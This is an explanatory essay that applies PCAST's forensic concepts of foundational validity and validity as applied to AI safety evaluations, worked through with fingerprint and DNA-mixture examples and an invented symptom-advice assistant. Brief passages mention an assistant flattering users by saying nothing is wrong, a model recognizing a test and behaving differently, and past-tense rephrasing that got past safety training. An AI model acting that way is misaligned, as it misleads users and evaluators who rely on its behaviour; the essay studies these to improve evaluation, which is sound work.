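# Showing that an AI safety evaluation covers the actual deployment conditions

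## Background: a valid method and a valid application in forensic science

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause harm or tends to. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments and outside auditors also run their own. The results inform decisions about who may use the model and for what. But users may bring tasks, wording and levels of difficulty that the testers never tried. For example, a model that does well on written medical exam questions can still mislead a patient who describes their symptoms badly. Anyone who relies on an evaluation therefore has to find out first whether the testing method works, and then whether its results hold for the particular use.

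The same two questions have been debated for years in forensic science, the use of scientific methods to examine evidence for the courts. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, called them foundational validity and validity as applied. Its 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* covers feature comparison, in which an examiner compares a mark or sample from a crime scene with one from a suspect and judges whether both came from the same source.

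The council had reason to worry about this work. By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 people convicted in American courts, and roughly half of those convictions rested partly on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy. In 2002, FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 170 microscopic hair comparisons. In 11 percent of the cases where an examiner had found a match, the hairs came from different people.

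### Two kinds of validity

A method has foundational validity when empirical studies have shown it to be accurate and consistent enough for its intended use. PCAST breaks this into three measurable properties. One examiner should get the same result on samples from the same sources, different examiners should agree about the same samples, and the answers should be right both when two samples share a source and when they do not. The method does not have to be perfect, but researchers must have measured how often it fails, because otherwise a court cannot interpret a match.

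A method has validity as applied in a particular case when the examiner applied it reliably and the studies behind it used samples relevant to that case.

PCAST designed foundational validity and validity as applied to be the scientific counterparts of two requirements in Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Foundational validity corresponds to clause (c), which requires testimony to be the product of reliable principles and methods. Validity as applied corresponds to clause (d), which in 2016 required the expert to have used those principles and methods reliably in the case at hand. An amendment of December 2023 reworded clause (d) to require that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application. PCAST left the decision to admit testimony to judges and addressed only what scientists should count as reliable.

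A method and its application can fail separately. Bitemark analysis is not a valid method. In a 2010 experiment that PCAST describes, researchers used a machine to make bites with one person's teeth, then withheld that person's dental model from the examiners. Board-certified specialists still matched the bites to the wrong person 17 percent of the time. Care in an individual case cannot fix such a method. Fingerprint comparison has a better foundation, but it can be misapplied. In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody. The examiner had used Mayfield's print to reinterpret five of the seven points first marked on the Madrid print, so that the two fitted better.

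### Which samples count as relevant

In Mayfield's case, the examiners did not apply the method properly. Validity as applied can also fail when the examiner does everything properly, because the studies used to validate the method may have tested samples unlike the one being examined.

PCAST set out its criteria for validation studies in Box 4. The samples must match the quality of the evidence that examiners meet in real cases, and they must come from the relevant populations. The frequency of genetic variants differs among ethnic groups, for example, so researchers need to estimate a DNA error rate for the major groups as well as for the country as a whole. There must also be enough samples. If a study finds no errors in 100 independent tests, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. With only 10 tests, it could be as high as 26 percent.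 Researchers should also keep the answers from the examiners, fix the design in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data, and more than one group should reach a similar result.

Box 5 covers the use of the method in a court case. The examiner must have shown, through tests with known answers, that they can apply the method, and must actually have applied it, keeping notes that other scientists can review. The examiner should then report the method's false positive rate and sensitivity from the foundational studies. The false positive rate is how often the method matches samples from different sources, and the sensitivity is how often it matches samples from the same source. The examiner must also demonstrate that the study samples are relevant to the facts of the case, and must claim no more than the evidence supports.

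The need to show relevance is easy to overlook because Box 4 already requires samples that are representative of casework. But a representative collection can still contain very few samples like the one before the court when the case is unusual.

The council illustrates this with fingerprints. Police take "known" prints under controlled conditions, pressing or scanning the whole finger cleanly. A "latent" print is one left on a surface such as a door frame, and it is often smudged or incomplete. An error rate measured on full, clear prints does not apply to smudged partial ones, which have less detail to compare and are more likely to resemble another person's print by chance. If examiners want to use the method on distorted fragments, someone has to measure its accuracy on them.

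In 2011, the FBI Laboratory published the largest test of the method up to that time. It was a black-box study, so the researchers counted right and wrong answers without studying how examiners reason. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different ones, and showed 100 pairs to each of 169 examiners. To make the non-matching pairs hard, they searched each latent print against a database of 58 million fingerprints and picked one of the closest wrong candidates. In 3,628 comparisons of prints from different fingers, the examiners declared a false match six times. This rate is 0.17 percent, or 1 in 604, but given the size of the study, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306.

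Those six errors give an average rate of 1 in 604 across all the non-matching pairs in the study, but accuracy varies with the quality of the print. Suppose all six had occurred in the tenth of comparisons with the poorest prints. The error rate would be about 1 in 60 for that tenth and zero for the rest. An examiner with a poor print who quoted 1 in 604 would then understate the error rate by a factor of ten, even though the study was sound and the examiner cited it correctly. PCAST therefore asked that future studies estimate error rates separately for prints of different quality.

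Such error rates can differ widely between studies. In a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police, the only other one that PCAST considered properly designed, examiners made 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24. The non-matching pairs should, if anything, have been easier to tell apart than those in the other study, because nobody had searched a database for lookalikes. The researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 errors were clerical but could not be sure, and PCAST refused to remove errors after the fact. It recommended telling juries about both studies. Jurors who hear that the rate could be "as high as 1 in 306" in one study and "as high as 1 in 18" in the other will reasonably want to know which figure is closer to the rate for the examiner and the print in their trial.

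### Why DNA mixtures are hard

The same problem can be seen in more detail with DNA, because scientists can identify the features that make a sample difficult to analyze and can make samples with those features. A profile from a well-preserved sample of one person's DNA is about as dependable as forensic evidence gets, and different laboratories reach the same answer with different equipment. Results become less dependable when several people have left DNA on the same object.

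A forensic DNA test reads the DNA at a set of fixed places. At each place a person normally has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent, and the two are sometimes identical. The instrument draws each allele as a peak on a chart, whose height roughly follows the amount of DNA. A sample from one person gives one or two peaks at each place, so an analyst can read the profile directly. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, compares a mixture of DNA from more than one person to several overlaid fingerprints, where it is unclear which ridge belongs to which finger.

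If two people produce four peaks at one place on the chart, numbered 12, 14, 15 and 17, the peaks can be divided between them in three ways: 12 and 14 against 15 and 17, 12 and 15 against 14 and 17, or 12 and 17 against 14 and 15. A third contributor adds more possible combinations and more overlap. Unrelated people often share common alleles, and relatives share even more, so three people who might have produced six peaks may produce only four, and the analyst can no longer be certain how many people contributed.

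Small amounts of DNA cause a different problem. The laboratory has to copy DNA many times before reading it, and when only a few cells are present, the copying starts from a small random draw. An allele that belongs in the profile can be missing ("drop out"), and a stray one can appear ("drop in"). If the analyst runs the same sample twice, the two charts may differ.

Unequal shares partly help the analyst, since tall peaks probably belong together and so do short ones. When two people contribute equally, peak heights can't be used to separate them. But the more unequal the mixture, the closer the minor contributor's peaks are to the background, and the minor contributor is often the suspect. Copying the DNA also produces "stutter", a small false peak beside a real one, and a minor contributor's real allele can be the same height as a major contributor's stutter.

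Analysts now handle this with probabilistic genotyping software, which weighs the possible combinations of alleles and produces a likelihood ratio: the probability of the observed chart if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if an unknown person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 supports the suspect's presence, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Results can vary widely. Butler and colleagues report that in one recent proficiency exercise, which used a four-person mixture with missing alleles, participants put the number of contributors anywhere from three to five. Their likelihood ratios for true contributors ranged from 10² to 10²⁸, and seven results wrongly excluded someone who was in the mixture. Some of the variation arose because participants used several programs and framed the comparison in different ways.

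Older methods performed worse. PCAST describes a Virginia murder trial in which the jury heard that the odds of a chance match to a mixed sample on a glove were 1 in 1.1 billion. A later analysis gave reasonable grounds for putting the odds near 1 in 2.

### Factor space

PCAST gave a range of conditions in which published evidence supported the new software, rather than calling it valid or invalid. The evidence supported some programs for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA, provided the total amount met the method's minimum. There was little evidence beyond that range. Papers on four-person mixtures had tested 7 and 17 distinct mixtures with one leading program, and 2 and 3 with the other. Of the seven methods in PCAST's summary slides, this was the only one where the issue was the range within which anyone had established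 reliability.

Butler and colleagues use a more general term, "factor space", for what the council was defining. Factor space comprises all the scenarios likely to occur in casework and the variables that distinguish them. For a DNA mixture, the main variables are the number of contributors, how many alleles they share, the proportions in which they contributed, and the amount and condition of the DNA. Each variable is a dimension, and each crime-scene sample or known sample from a validation study is a point in the space. One can then ask how many known samples lie near a given crime-scene sample.

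The NIST team set out to assess the reliability of mixture interpretation using public data. Because too many variables affect the result, the team declined to give an overall verdict and considers it wrong to apply any general statement of reliability to a particular case. A figure pooled across many kinds of sample and many programs mostly reflects whichever kinds the researchers tested most. Even when a method is sound, Butler and colleagues write, its application in an individual case "may or may not be reliable".

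A laboratory that mixes DNA from known people can check whether a likelihood ratio supports the correct explanation, but not whether a ratio of a billion should have been a million, because no reference value exists. The ratio depends on the model, the assumptions and the pair of explanations being compared. Researchers can test whether a program's ratios are right on average across many known samples, and the review encourages them to, but the result again describes a collection of cases.

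Butler and colleagues want whoever has to judge the result to have validation data from known samples "similar in complexity to the sample in the case", rather than an overall figure. How much to trust a program then depends on how often people have tested it on such samples, how it performed on them, and how closely they match the evidence.

Often no known sample will exactly match the evidence. Even a coarse grid with four contributor counts, five amounts of DNA, five sets of proportions, three levels of degradation and three degrees of allele sharing has 900 cells. One of the larger comparisons in the NIST review used 428 mixtures, which would leave more than half of those cells empty. According to the review's section on case-similar data, a model that works on known samples may reasonably be expected to work on new but similar ones. If it also performs well on samples more complex than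 the evidence, with more contributors, less DNA or worse degradation, that gives some confidence about the evidence even when few known samples resemble it closely. Good performance on easier samples does not support the same inference about harder ones. The argument is also weaker when the known samples are harder in one respect but easier in another. For example, a mixture with plenty of DNA from five people is not clearly a harder test than one with almost no DNA from two.

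### A sample outside the range

Butler and colleagues mention that a laboratory may, for example, set limits of up to four people in a mixture and at least 100 picograms of DNA in total (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). Suppose a laboratory has those limits and a record of 400 comparisons on mixtures it made itself. A comparison counts as correct if the likelihood ratio was above 1 for a person who contributed to the mixture, or below 1 for a person who did not. Apart from the limits, the numbers here are invented.

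| Known mixtures | Comparisons | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, 100 pg or more | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Three people, 100 pg or more | 140 | 139 | 99% |
| Four people, 100 pg or more, each supplying at least 15% | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| Four people, 100 pg or more, smallest share under 15% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Four people, under 100 pg | 0 | – | – |
| All | 400 | 392 | 98% |

Police send a crime lab a swab from the steering wheel of a stolen car. It holds 60 picograms of DNA, apparently from four people. The suspect's profile fits the person who left the least, about 10 percent of the total. That is 6 picograms, roughly the amount of DNA in a single human cell.

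The laboratory's overall accuracy figure of 98 percent is true but of no use for this swab. Half of the comparisons behind it involved only two people, and none involved so little DNA. Although the swab's number of contributors is within the range the laboratory tested, its amount of DNA is not, and one variable out of range is enough to make the figure inapplicable. The closest tested samples are the four-person mixtures with a small contributor, where the method was right 70 percent of the time. Those samples all had more DNA, which made them easier than the swab, so the method's accuracy on the swab could be below 70 percent.

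The laboratory also cannot be sure which part of the factor space the swab falls in. It knows how many people contributed to each mixture it made, but it can only estimate the number for the swab, and with so little DNA the true number may be three or five.

An analyst in this position can decline to interpret the sample, or can extend the range by mixing DNA from four volunteers in the sample's proportions and the same tiny amount, then running the software on the mixtures. PCAST notes that a laboratory can prepare and copy hundreds of mixtures within a few weeks. If 100 independent comparisons with people known to be absent produced no false support, the laboratory could say that the false positive rate for samples of this kind is probably no higher than 3 percent. Separate comparisons with people known to be present would show how often the method misses a true contributor.

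In an actual comparison of eight laboratories in 2024, results became essentially identical once a contributor had supplied about 100 to 150 picograms of DNA, many times what the suspect left on the wheel. Butler and colleagues note that the researchers did not say whether laboratories should restrict themselves to such amounts.

### The dispute over the criteria

Much of the forensic profession rejected the 2016 report at once. Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, lists the responses. Attorney General Loretta Lynch announced that the Department of Justice would not adopt the recommendations. The FBI called the criteria "subjectively derived" and said that the council had ignored many published studies that met them. The American Society of Crime Lab Directors objected to the methodology, and the federal firearms bureau complained that the council had not addressed studies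 submitted to it. Some practitioners pointed out that nobody had peer-reviewed the report, though peer review is one of the tests courts apply to scientific evidence.

The charge of subjectivity is partly justified. PCAST required several independent studies before it would call a method valid. It accepted fingerprint analysis on the basis of two studies but did not accept firearms analysis as valid, because it found only one suitably designed study. There are good reasons to want a second study, but drawing the line between one and two is a judgment call. In a later addendum, PCAST maintained its main principle that the only way to learn how reliable a judgment-based method is is to test how often examiners get the right answer. Experience can't replace such tests, because examiners seldom find out whether they were right in real cases.

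Critics have objected less to the demand for relevant samples, and the FBI's rules include a version of it. The FBI's quality standards for DNA laboratories, which Butler and colleagues cite, require validation studies to cover the numbers of contributors, amounts of DNA and mixture proportions that a laboratory expects to interpret in casework. The dispute is mostly about how much evidence is enough and who gets to inspect it.

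Another complaint is that a general error rate should not be applied to a particular examiner. Critics argue that studies average over good and bad practitioners, so it is unfair to judge a careful examiner by other people's mistakes. The Department of Justice made a similar argument about whole laboratories. It told PCAST that the Miami-Dade rate of 1 in 24 was unlikely to hold at the FBI, where a second examiner checks identifications and would have caught errors on that scale. It also proposed multiplying the two examiners' error rates together, which would turn the FBI study's figure of 1 in 604 into about 1 in 365,000.

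PCAST replied that the multiplication assumes two examiners err independently, which may not be true because a print that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The available data suggest that checking helps. Five of the six false matches in the FBI study involved pairs that a large majority of examiners had correctly excluded, and when second examiners in Miami rechecked 15 of the false matches, they repeated none of them. But 15 is a small number, and nobody had measured how much routine independent checking lowers the error rate. PCAST suggested that outsiders evaluate the FBI's checks to measure this.

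The complaint is partly correct. Examiners do differ in accuracy, which is why PCAST wanted each of them tested on material as difficult as their casework. But an individual examiner may also be worse than average, and may be less accurate in casework than in a study if they have heard that the suspect confessed. Anyone who believes that the general rate does not fit has to show what rate does, with data from that examiner or laboratory on comparable samples. Box 5 sets the same requirement for the evidence. Without such data, the general rate is still the best available starting point, and dropping it would leave the jury with no rate.

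The argument continued in 2025 and 2026. NIST released its final DNA review on 19 December 2024, after receiving 63 sets of public comments (NIST, 2024), and planned to present the findings at forensic conferences over the following year. The review uses both of the council's terms. It also reports that laboratories and journals still publish too little detail for an outsider to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is. NIST has no power to regulate laboratories, so the question of whether a study fits a case still comes up trial by trial. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, refers judges to the 2016 report. Law schools also teach the report. H2O's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a page of readings for a spring 2026 law course, assigns the chapter that defines the two kinds of validity but makes the four pages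 on validity as applied optional.

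## What the distinction means for AI evaluations

Anyone who tests an AI model before release has to answer the same two questions as a forensic laboratory. In an invented example, a company is about to release a medical assistant. Users describe their symptoms, and the assistant, which may ask some questions first, tells them to stay at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency department. Its most dangerous mistake would be to tell someone with an emergency to wait. The company needs a test that can detect this mistake, and it needs to know whether the test would detect it in real users' conversations.

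### The forensic terms one by one

| Forensic science | AI evaluation | The symptom-advice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Test cases, elicitation and a scoring rule | Descriptions of illnesses, a way of putting them to the assistant, and a rule for what counts as dangerous advice |
| Examiner | The people who run the test, and the people or models that grade the answers | The company's testers, with doctors or a language model as graders |
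| Sample in the case | The model in its deployment conditions | The released assistant in conversation with its users |
| Sample with known truth | A test case with an established answer, or a model that definitely has or lacks the problem | A description of a confirmed heart attack, or a version of the assistant that definitely underrates emergencies |
| Error rate | How often the evaluation misses a real problem or reports one that is absent | How often the company would pass a dangerous assistant or fail a safe one |

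Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can or will do. Deployment conditions are the tasks, users, inputs, difficulty, system configuration and scale involved in the model's actual use.

Evaluators need ground truth for both the grader and the whole evaluation. They can check whether the grader marks advice correctly by giving it a case whose answer doctors have confirmed. They can also run the whole evaluation on a model known to give dangerous advice and see whether it flags that model.

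Graders need checking because many of them are now language models. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), researchers had models grade 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell, after computing the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. When Claude Opus was given the correct answers, its agreement with the true scores was 0.982, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Without them, agreement fell to 0.557, and supplying relevant passages of evidence barely helped. Some freely downloadable models, grading without the correct answers, gave first place to systems that had made things up.

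Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, point out that people ask language models some questions that have no correct answer to check against, such as what a policy is worth or how to weigh competing values. They borrow checks from economists who survey people about what they would pay for things. For example, willingness to buy should fall as the price rises. Of six models, two older ones failed the most basic check, and the two newest passed every check the researchers could score. Passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct. For the symptom-advice assistant, doctors can establish whether a patient was having a heart attack. They cannot establish in the same way how many needless hospital trips are worth one heart attack caught early, so an error rate can cover only the first kind of question.

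### What it means to miss something

Capability evaluations and safety evaluations can miss different things. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves and whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them.

In a capability evaluation, a miss means the model can do the task but the testers failed to get it to, perhaps because they used weak prompts or allowed too little time. One success is therefore much stronger evidence than one failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference using odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a procedure wrongly reports a capability 1 percent of the time, a single success that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the capability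 by about 100. When the output is rare, failures on a fixed list of prompts barely change the odds, however long the list.

A safety evaluation usually misses bad behavior because nobody tried the situation in which it occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got past a model's safety training. A tester who used only the present tense would have seen only refusals. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that a few serious deviations can change the verdict on a model's overall safety, so good behavior in most situations is weak evidence about the rest. Testers who suspect hidden misbehavior should therefore try more situations, rather than try harder at the same task as they should when they suspect a hidden capability.

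The symptom-advice assistant needs both kinds of test. It may be unable to recognize a heart attack from a patient's description, or it may recognize one and still say that nothing is wrong because the user wants to hear it.

The consequences of error also differ from those in court. PCAST treats false positives as especially important because they can lead to the conviction of an innocent person. In an AI safety evaluation, a false negative is usually worse because it lets a dangerous model through. A false positive can also do harm by keeping a useful system from people who need it.

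### What foundational validity would require

PCAST's three properties also apply to AI evaluations. A team that repeats an evaluation should get the same result, other teams and graders should reach that result too, and the result should be correct for models whose true condition is known.

Many researchers do not even report whether graders agree. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Of these, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrected for chance. Caban picked papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share without one may be lower across the field.

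Agreement is not enough. Some agent tests use a fixed scoring rule, which can give the same wrong verdict every time. Caban cites a set of airline-booking tasks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. Graders can also agree completely about conversations with simulated users who do not behave like real ones.

As in forensic science, experience in the field cannot replace tests on known cases. PCAST describes a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake, so he was assuming that every mistake had come to light. A developer who points to a year of use without a reported incident makes the same assumption. Someone the assistant wrongly told to wait may die or never learn that the advice was wrong, so the mistake may go unreported.

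Evaluators also have to decide how to count inconclusive results. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that returns 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 comparisons. The method is wrong in 1 percent of all comparisons but in 100 percent of those where it gives an answer, and PCAST wants juries to hear the second figure. In an AI evaluation, a run may crash or reach its time limit before the model does anything harmful. If the evaluator counts such runs as passes, the model looks safer than the evidence shows.

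### Positive controls and the two detection rates

To find out how often an evaluation catches a real problem, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model that has the problem. The company could train a copy of its assistant to underrate emergencies and see whether the copy fails the evaluation.

Kaur uses two rates to work out what a clean result is worth. The first, q1, is how often the procedure finds the problem when it is there. The second, q0, is how often the procedure reports the problem when the model is in fact acceptable. They correspond to the sensitivity and false positive rate of a forensic method. After one clean result, the odds of a problem are multiplied by

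(1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

Suppose that q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1. A bad model passes 10 percent of the time and a good one 90 percent of the time, so a pass divides the odds that the model is bad by 9. If the company put the probability of a bad model at 50 percent before the test, it should now put it at 10 percent.

Now suppose that q1 is still 0.9 but q0 is 0.85, perhaps because the grader marks almost any advice to stay at home as dangerous. Good models then pass only 15 percent of the time. A clean result divides the odds of a problem by just 1.5, which lowers its probability from 50 percent to 40 percent. Five clean results from independent runs would divide the odds by about 7.6, still less than a single clean result from the better procedure. A failed test would also be weak evidence of a problem, since good models fail almost as often as bad ones.

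Both procedures catch 90 percent of bad models, so anyone who saw only q1 would think them equally good. These values are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none publish how often their procedure catches these models.

Measuring q0 is harder because evaluators need a model they can be sure is acceptable. If they have no exact figure, a cautious upper limit is enough. If q1 is 0.9 and the company can show only that q0 is at most 0.5, a clean result still divides the odds by at least 5.

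The positive control may be a poor stand-in for a model that developed the problem on its own. Researchers deliberately plant behavior in models to test tools for studying a model's internal workings. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should show the planted behavior reliably and remain about as capable as the model it came from. Six earlier projects it reviews all reported how often the behavior appeared, but none fully reported whether the model had kept its general conversational ability. A control that training has damaged may be unusually easy to catch, which would make q1 too high. Forensic science has a similar weakness in its proficiency tests for examiners. PCAST quotes the president of the leading American firm that provides these tests as saying that "Easy tests are favored by the community."

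### A valid test that does not cover the use

Even if the company measures both rates carefully, it measures them under particular conditions. Kaur stresses that a detection rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat testers have in mind and the way they choose their trials, as well as the model.

Suppose the company's positive control underrates emergencies however the user describes them, and the evaluation catches it 90 percent of the time. The assistant that the company wants to release has a narrower fault: it recognizes emergencies described in clear medical language but underrates those described vaguely. If only a few test cases are vague, q1 for this fault might be 0.5. With q0 at 0.1, a clean result then divides the odds of the fault by 1.8 instead of 9, so a 50 percent probability falls only to about 36 percent. If no test cases are vague, the faulty assistant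 passes as often as a good one, and a clean result gives no evidence about the fault. The company could not have learned this from the positive control, because the control's fault showed up in the cases that the test did contain.

Kaur generalizes the point by supposing that all the harm occurs in one kind of situation, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the deployment. The model could then pass the test and cause harm nearly every time someone used it. A clean result therefore sets no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the evaluator adds a linking assumption, a stated reason to believe that results from tested conditions hold in untested ones. For instance, the company might assume that the wording of a complaint doesn't affect the advice, which it could check by describing the same illnesses to the assistant in both clear and vague language.

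### Where the analogy breaks down

A fingerprint examiner can see how smudged a print is and look for studies of similar prints, but an AI evaluator has to describe future conditions. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) regards prediction as a core part of evaluation, since calling a system fit for its purpose means predicting how it will perform. That prediction can be wrong even if every test was sound. The closest forensic parallel is the analyst who can only estimate how many people left DNA on a steering wheel.

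Deployment is also more varied than casework. A handful of variables describe most of what makes a DNA mixture difficult, whereas users can combine tasks in any way they like, such as solving an equation through poetry in Latin, which is Burden's example. The number of tests needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with three levels each give 59,049 combinations.

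Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that past conversations alone cannot establish what users will write next, because that depends partly on how the model responds. If the symptom-advice assistant asks whether a pain spreads to the arm, the user's next message may contain a fact that would not otherwise have come up. A new version that asks different questions will receive different messages, so even a complete record of last year's conversations may not represent next year's. Unlike a fingerprint, a model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it.

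These differences limit what an evaluator can claim, but the evaluator still needs known cases, measured error rates and evidence that the test resembles actual use. For a tightly bounded workflow, Mukundan and colleagues think it may be possible to defend a statistical model of what users will enter. In other cases they recommend testing plausible scenarios and making narrower claims, with explicit boundaries such as tasks, populations, languages and model versions. Such a claim holds only while the deployment stays within those boundaries, so an evaluator has to keep checking whether the deployment has changed, which a laboratory does not have to do for a fingerprint it has already analysed.

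### Construct validity and external validity

AI researchers have adopted terms for these problems from research on psychological and educational tests. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. External validity is the extent to which a study's results hold outside that study.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the construct validity and external validity of 19 studies of properties that might make AI systems uncontrollable, such as deception and the ability to copy themselves. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. Three of the authors scored each one independently and settled differences by majority vote. They rated construct validity "reasonable" in seven assessments and external validity "reasonable" in none. The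 scores are judgments, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The team thinks high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, because researchers cannot responsibly recreate the real conditions.

Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to demonstrate both kinds of validity before they rely on what an AI system infers about people. They also require internal validity, meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion within the setting studied. One of their examples is software that detects a diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible signs that specialists can confirm, so there is good reason to think the software measures what it is meant to measure. Whether a particular clinic should base referrals on it also depends on the clinic's patients and image quality. The developer would supply evidence of what the software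 can do, and the clinic would have to justify using it.

Foundational validity thus includes construct validity, internal validity and measured error rates, while validity as applied overlaps with external validity. Which of the two a problem falls under depends on the claim being made. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on how much text an agent may process during a task. If the claim is about what the model can do at all, the limit is a problem of internal validity, because it may have stopped a capable model from finishing. If the claim is only about the model under that limit, the test is sound, but anyone who deploys the model with a higher limit faces a problem of external validity.

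"Validity as applied" is broader than external validity, although the two are largely the same for the choice of test cases. When PCAST requires an examiner to show that the study samples are relevant to the case, it is asking for evidence of external validity. But its criteria also cover the examiner's competence, the conduct of the analysis and the wording of the conclusion. A company could design a test that represents its users perfectly and then run it on the wrong version of the assistant. The study design would have good external validity, but the result would not show how the released version behaves.

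"External validity" is also a loose term. Burden separates validity across subjects from validity across situations. A written intelligence test that works for people fails for dogs, which cannot read, and a test that works in the laboratory may fail in ordinary use. The psychologist Samuel Messick counted external validity as part of construct validity. Readers who see "limited external validity" in a report may not know which people, tasks or settings the results cover.

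The two terms also differ in where an assessment starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes external validity as whether a causal relationship holds across variations in people, settings, treatments and outcomes. An evaluator assessing external validity starts with a study and asks how widely its findings apply, while one assessing validity as applied starts with a particular use and asks what evidence covers it. The same study can therefore do well on one and poorly on the other. A study of nurses who enter symptoms on a fixed form has poor external validity, because its results may not hold for the general public, but it could still be the right evidence for a clinic where nurses use that form. A study of thousands of members of the public would apply much more widely, but a children's hospital could not rely on it if hardly any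 of the cases involved infants.

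## Writing down the conditions the claim is about

An evaluator who starts from a particular use needs a description of that use. If the company with the symptom-advice assistant starts with the claim "the assistant is safe to deploy", no test could confirm or refute it, because it doesn't specify which version the company means, who will use the assistant and for what, how difficult their cases will be, how many conversations there will be, or how many mistakes the company would accept.

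Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, drafts a testable claim about a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. The company will accept a version only if it is 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent (an illustrative figure) of billing-dispute conversations involve a serious failure, such as wrong guidance about a bill or the disclosure of private account details. The claim is testable because it specifies the users, the unit to count, how severe an error must be to count as a failure, and how strong the evidence must be.

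Each term needs a definition before testing starts. In Zhao's example, a conversation begins with a new dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, goes to a human agent, gives up or reaches a length limit. The company has to decide whether a handover to a human counts as a success. The version includes the model, its instructions, its filters and the documents it can search, because changing any of them can change the answers. Evaluators also need to name the model exactly. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, point out that one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different reports. Only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a dated release.

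The corresponding claim for the symptom-advice assistant is that the released version gives dangerous advice in at most 1 percent of its conversations with the public. Dangerous advice is advice that doctors who know the diagnosis would expect to lead to serious harm. The company expects the following traffic (the numbers are invented):

| Conversations | Share of traffic |
|---|---|
| Short questions in English | 60% |
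| Long conversations in English | 25% |
| Other languages | 12% |
| Vaguely described emergencies | 3% |

At the 1 percent limit, 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations could contain dangerous advice. The risk to one person depends on how often they use the assistant. Someone who has ten conversations, each with an independent 1 percent risk, has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of getting dangerous advice at least once. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability over repeated use, as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure. An overall limit can also hide a high failure rate in one group of conversations. If the assistant made no other mistakes, it could mishandle a third of the vaguely described emergencies and still meet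 the 1 percent limit, so the company may want a separate limit for them.

### The evaluation boundary

The claim also needs a record of what it leaves out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, call the limits of a finding its evaluation boundary and give a six-item list for describing it. They write about outside bodies that would check AI systems, but a company's own testers could use the same list, shown here with entries for the assistant.

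| What the record must state | The symptom-advice assistant |
|---|---|
| The system, with its version, components and integrations | The released model with its instructions, filters and app |
| Purpose, permitted and excluded uses, operating environment | Advice on where to seek care; no advice on doses of medicine; used at home, without a clinician |
| Users, operators, other people affected, and who makes the decisions | Members of the public and the relatives they ask about; the user decides what to do |
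| Inputs, outputs, and outside tools and systems that influence the result | Typed messages in, written advice out; no access to medical records |
| Controls and oversight that the finding covers | A standing notice in the app to call an ambulance in an emergency |
| What the evaluators did not review, and how that limits the conclusion | Voice input, so the result does not cover spoken descriptions |

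Exclusions are easy to forget because they produce no results to report, but a reader who sees no mention of voice input may assume that it was tested. Kalkar and colleagues apply a finding only to a defined service, never to a developer, model family or brand. They say it should not automatically extend to another workflow, customer base or jurisdiction, and they want a new review when the model changes.

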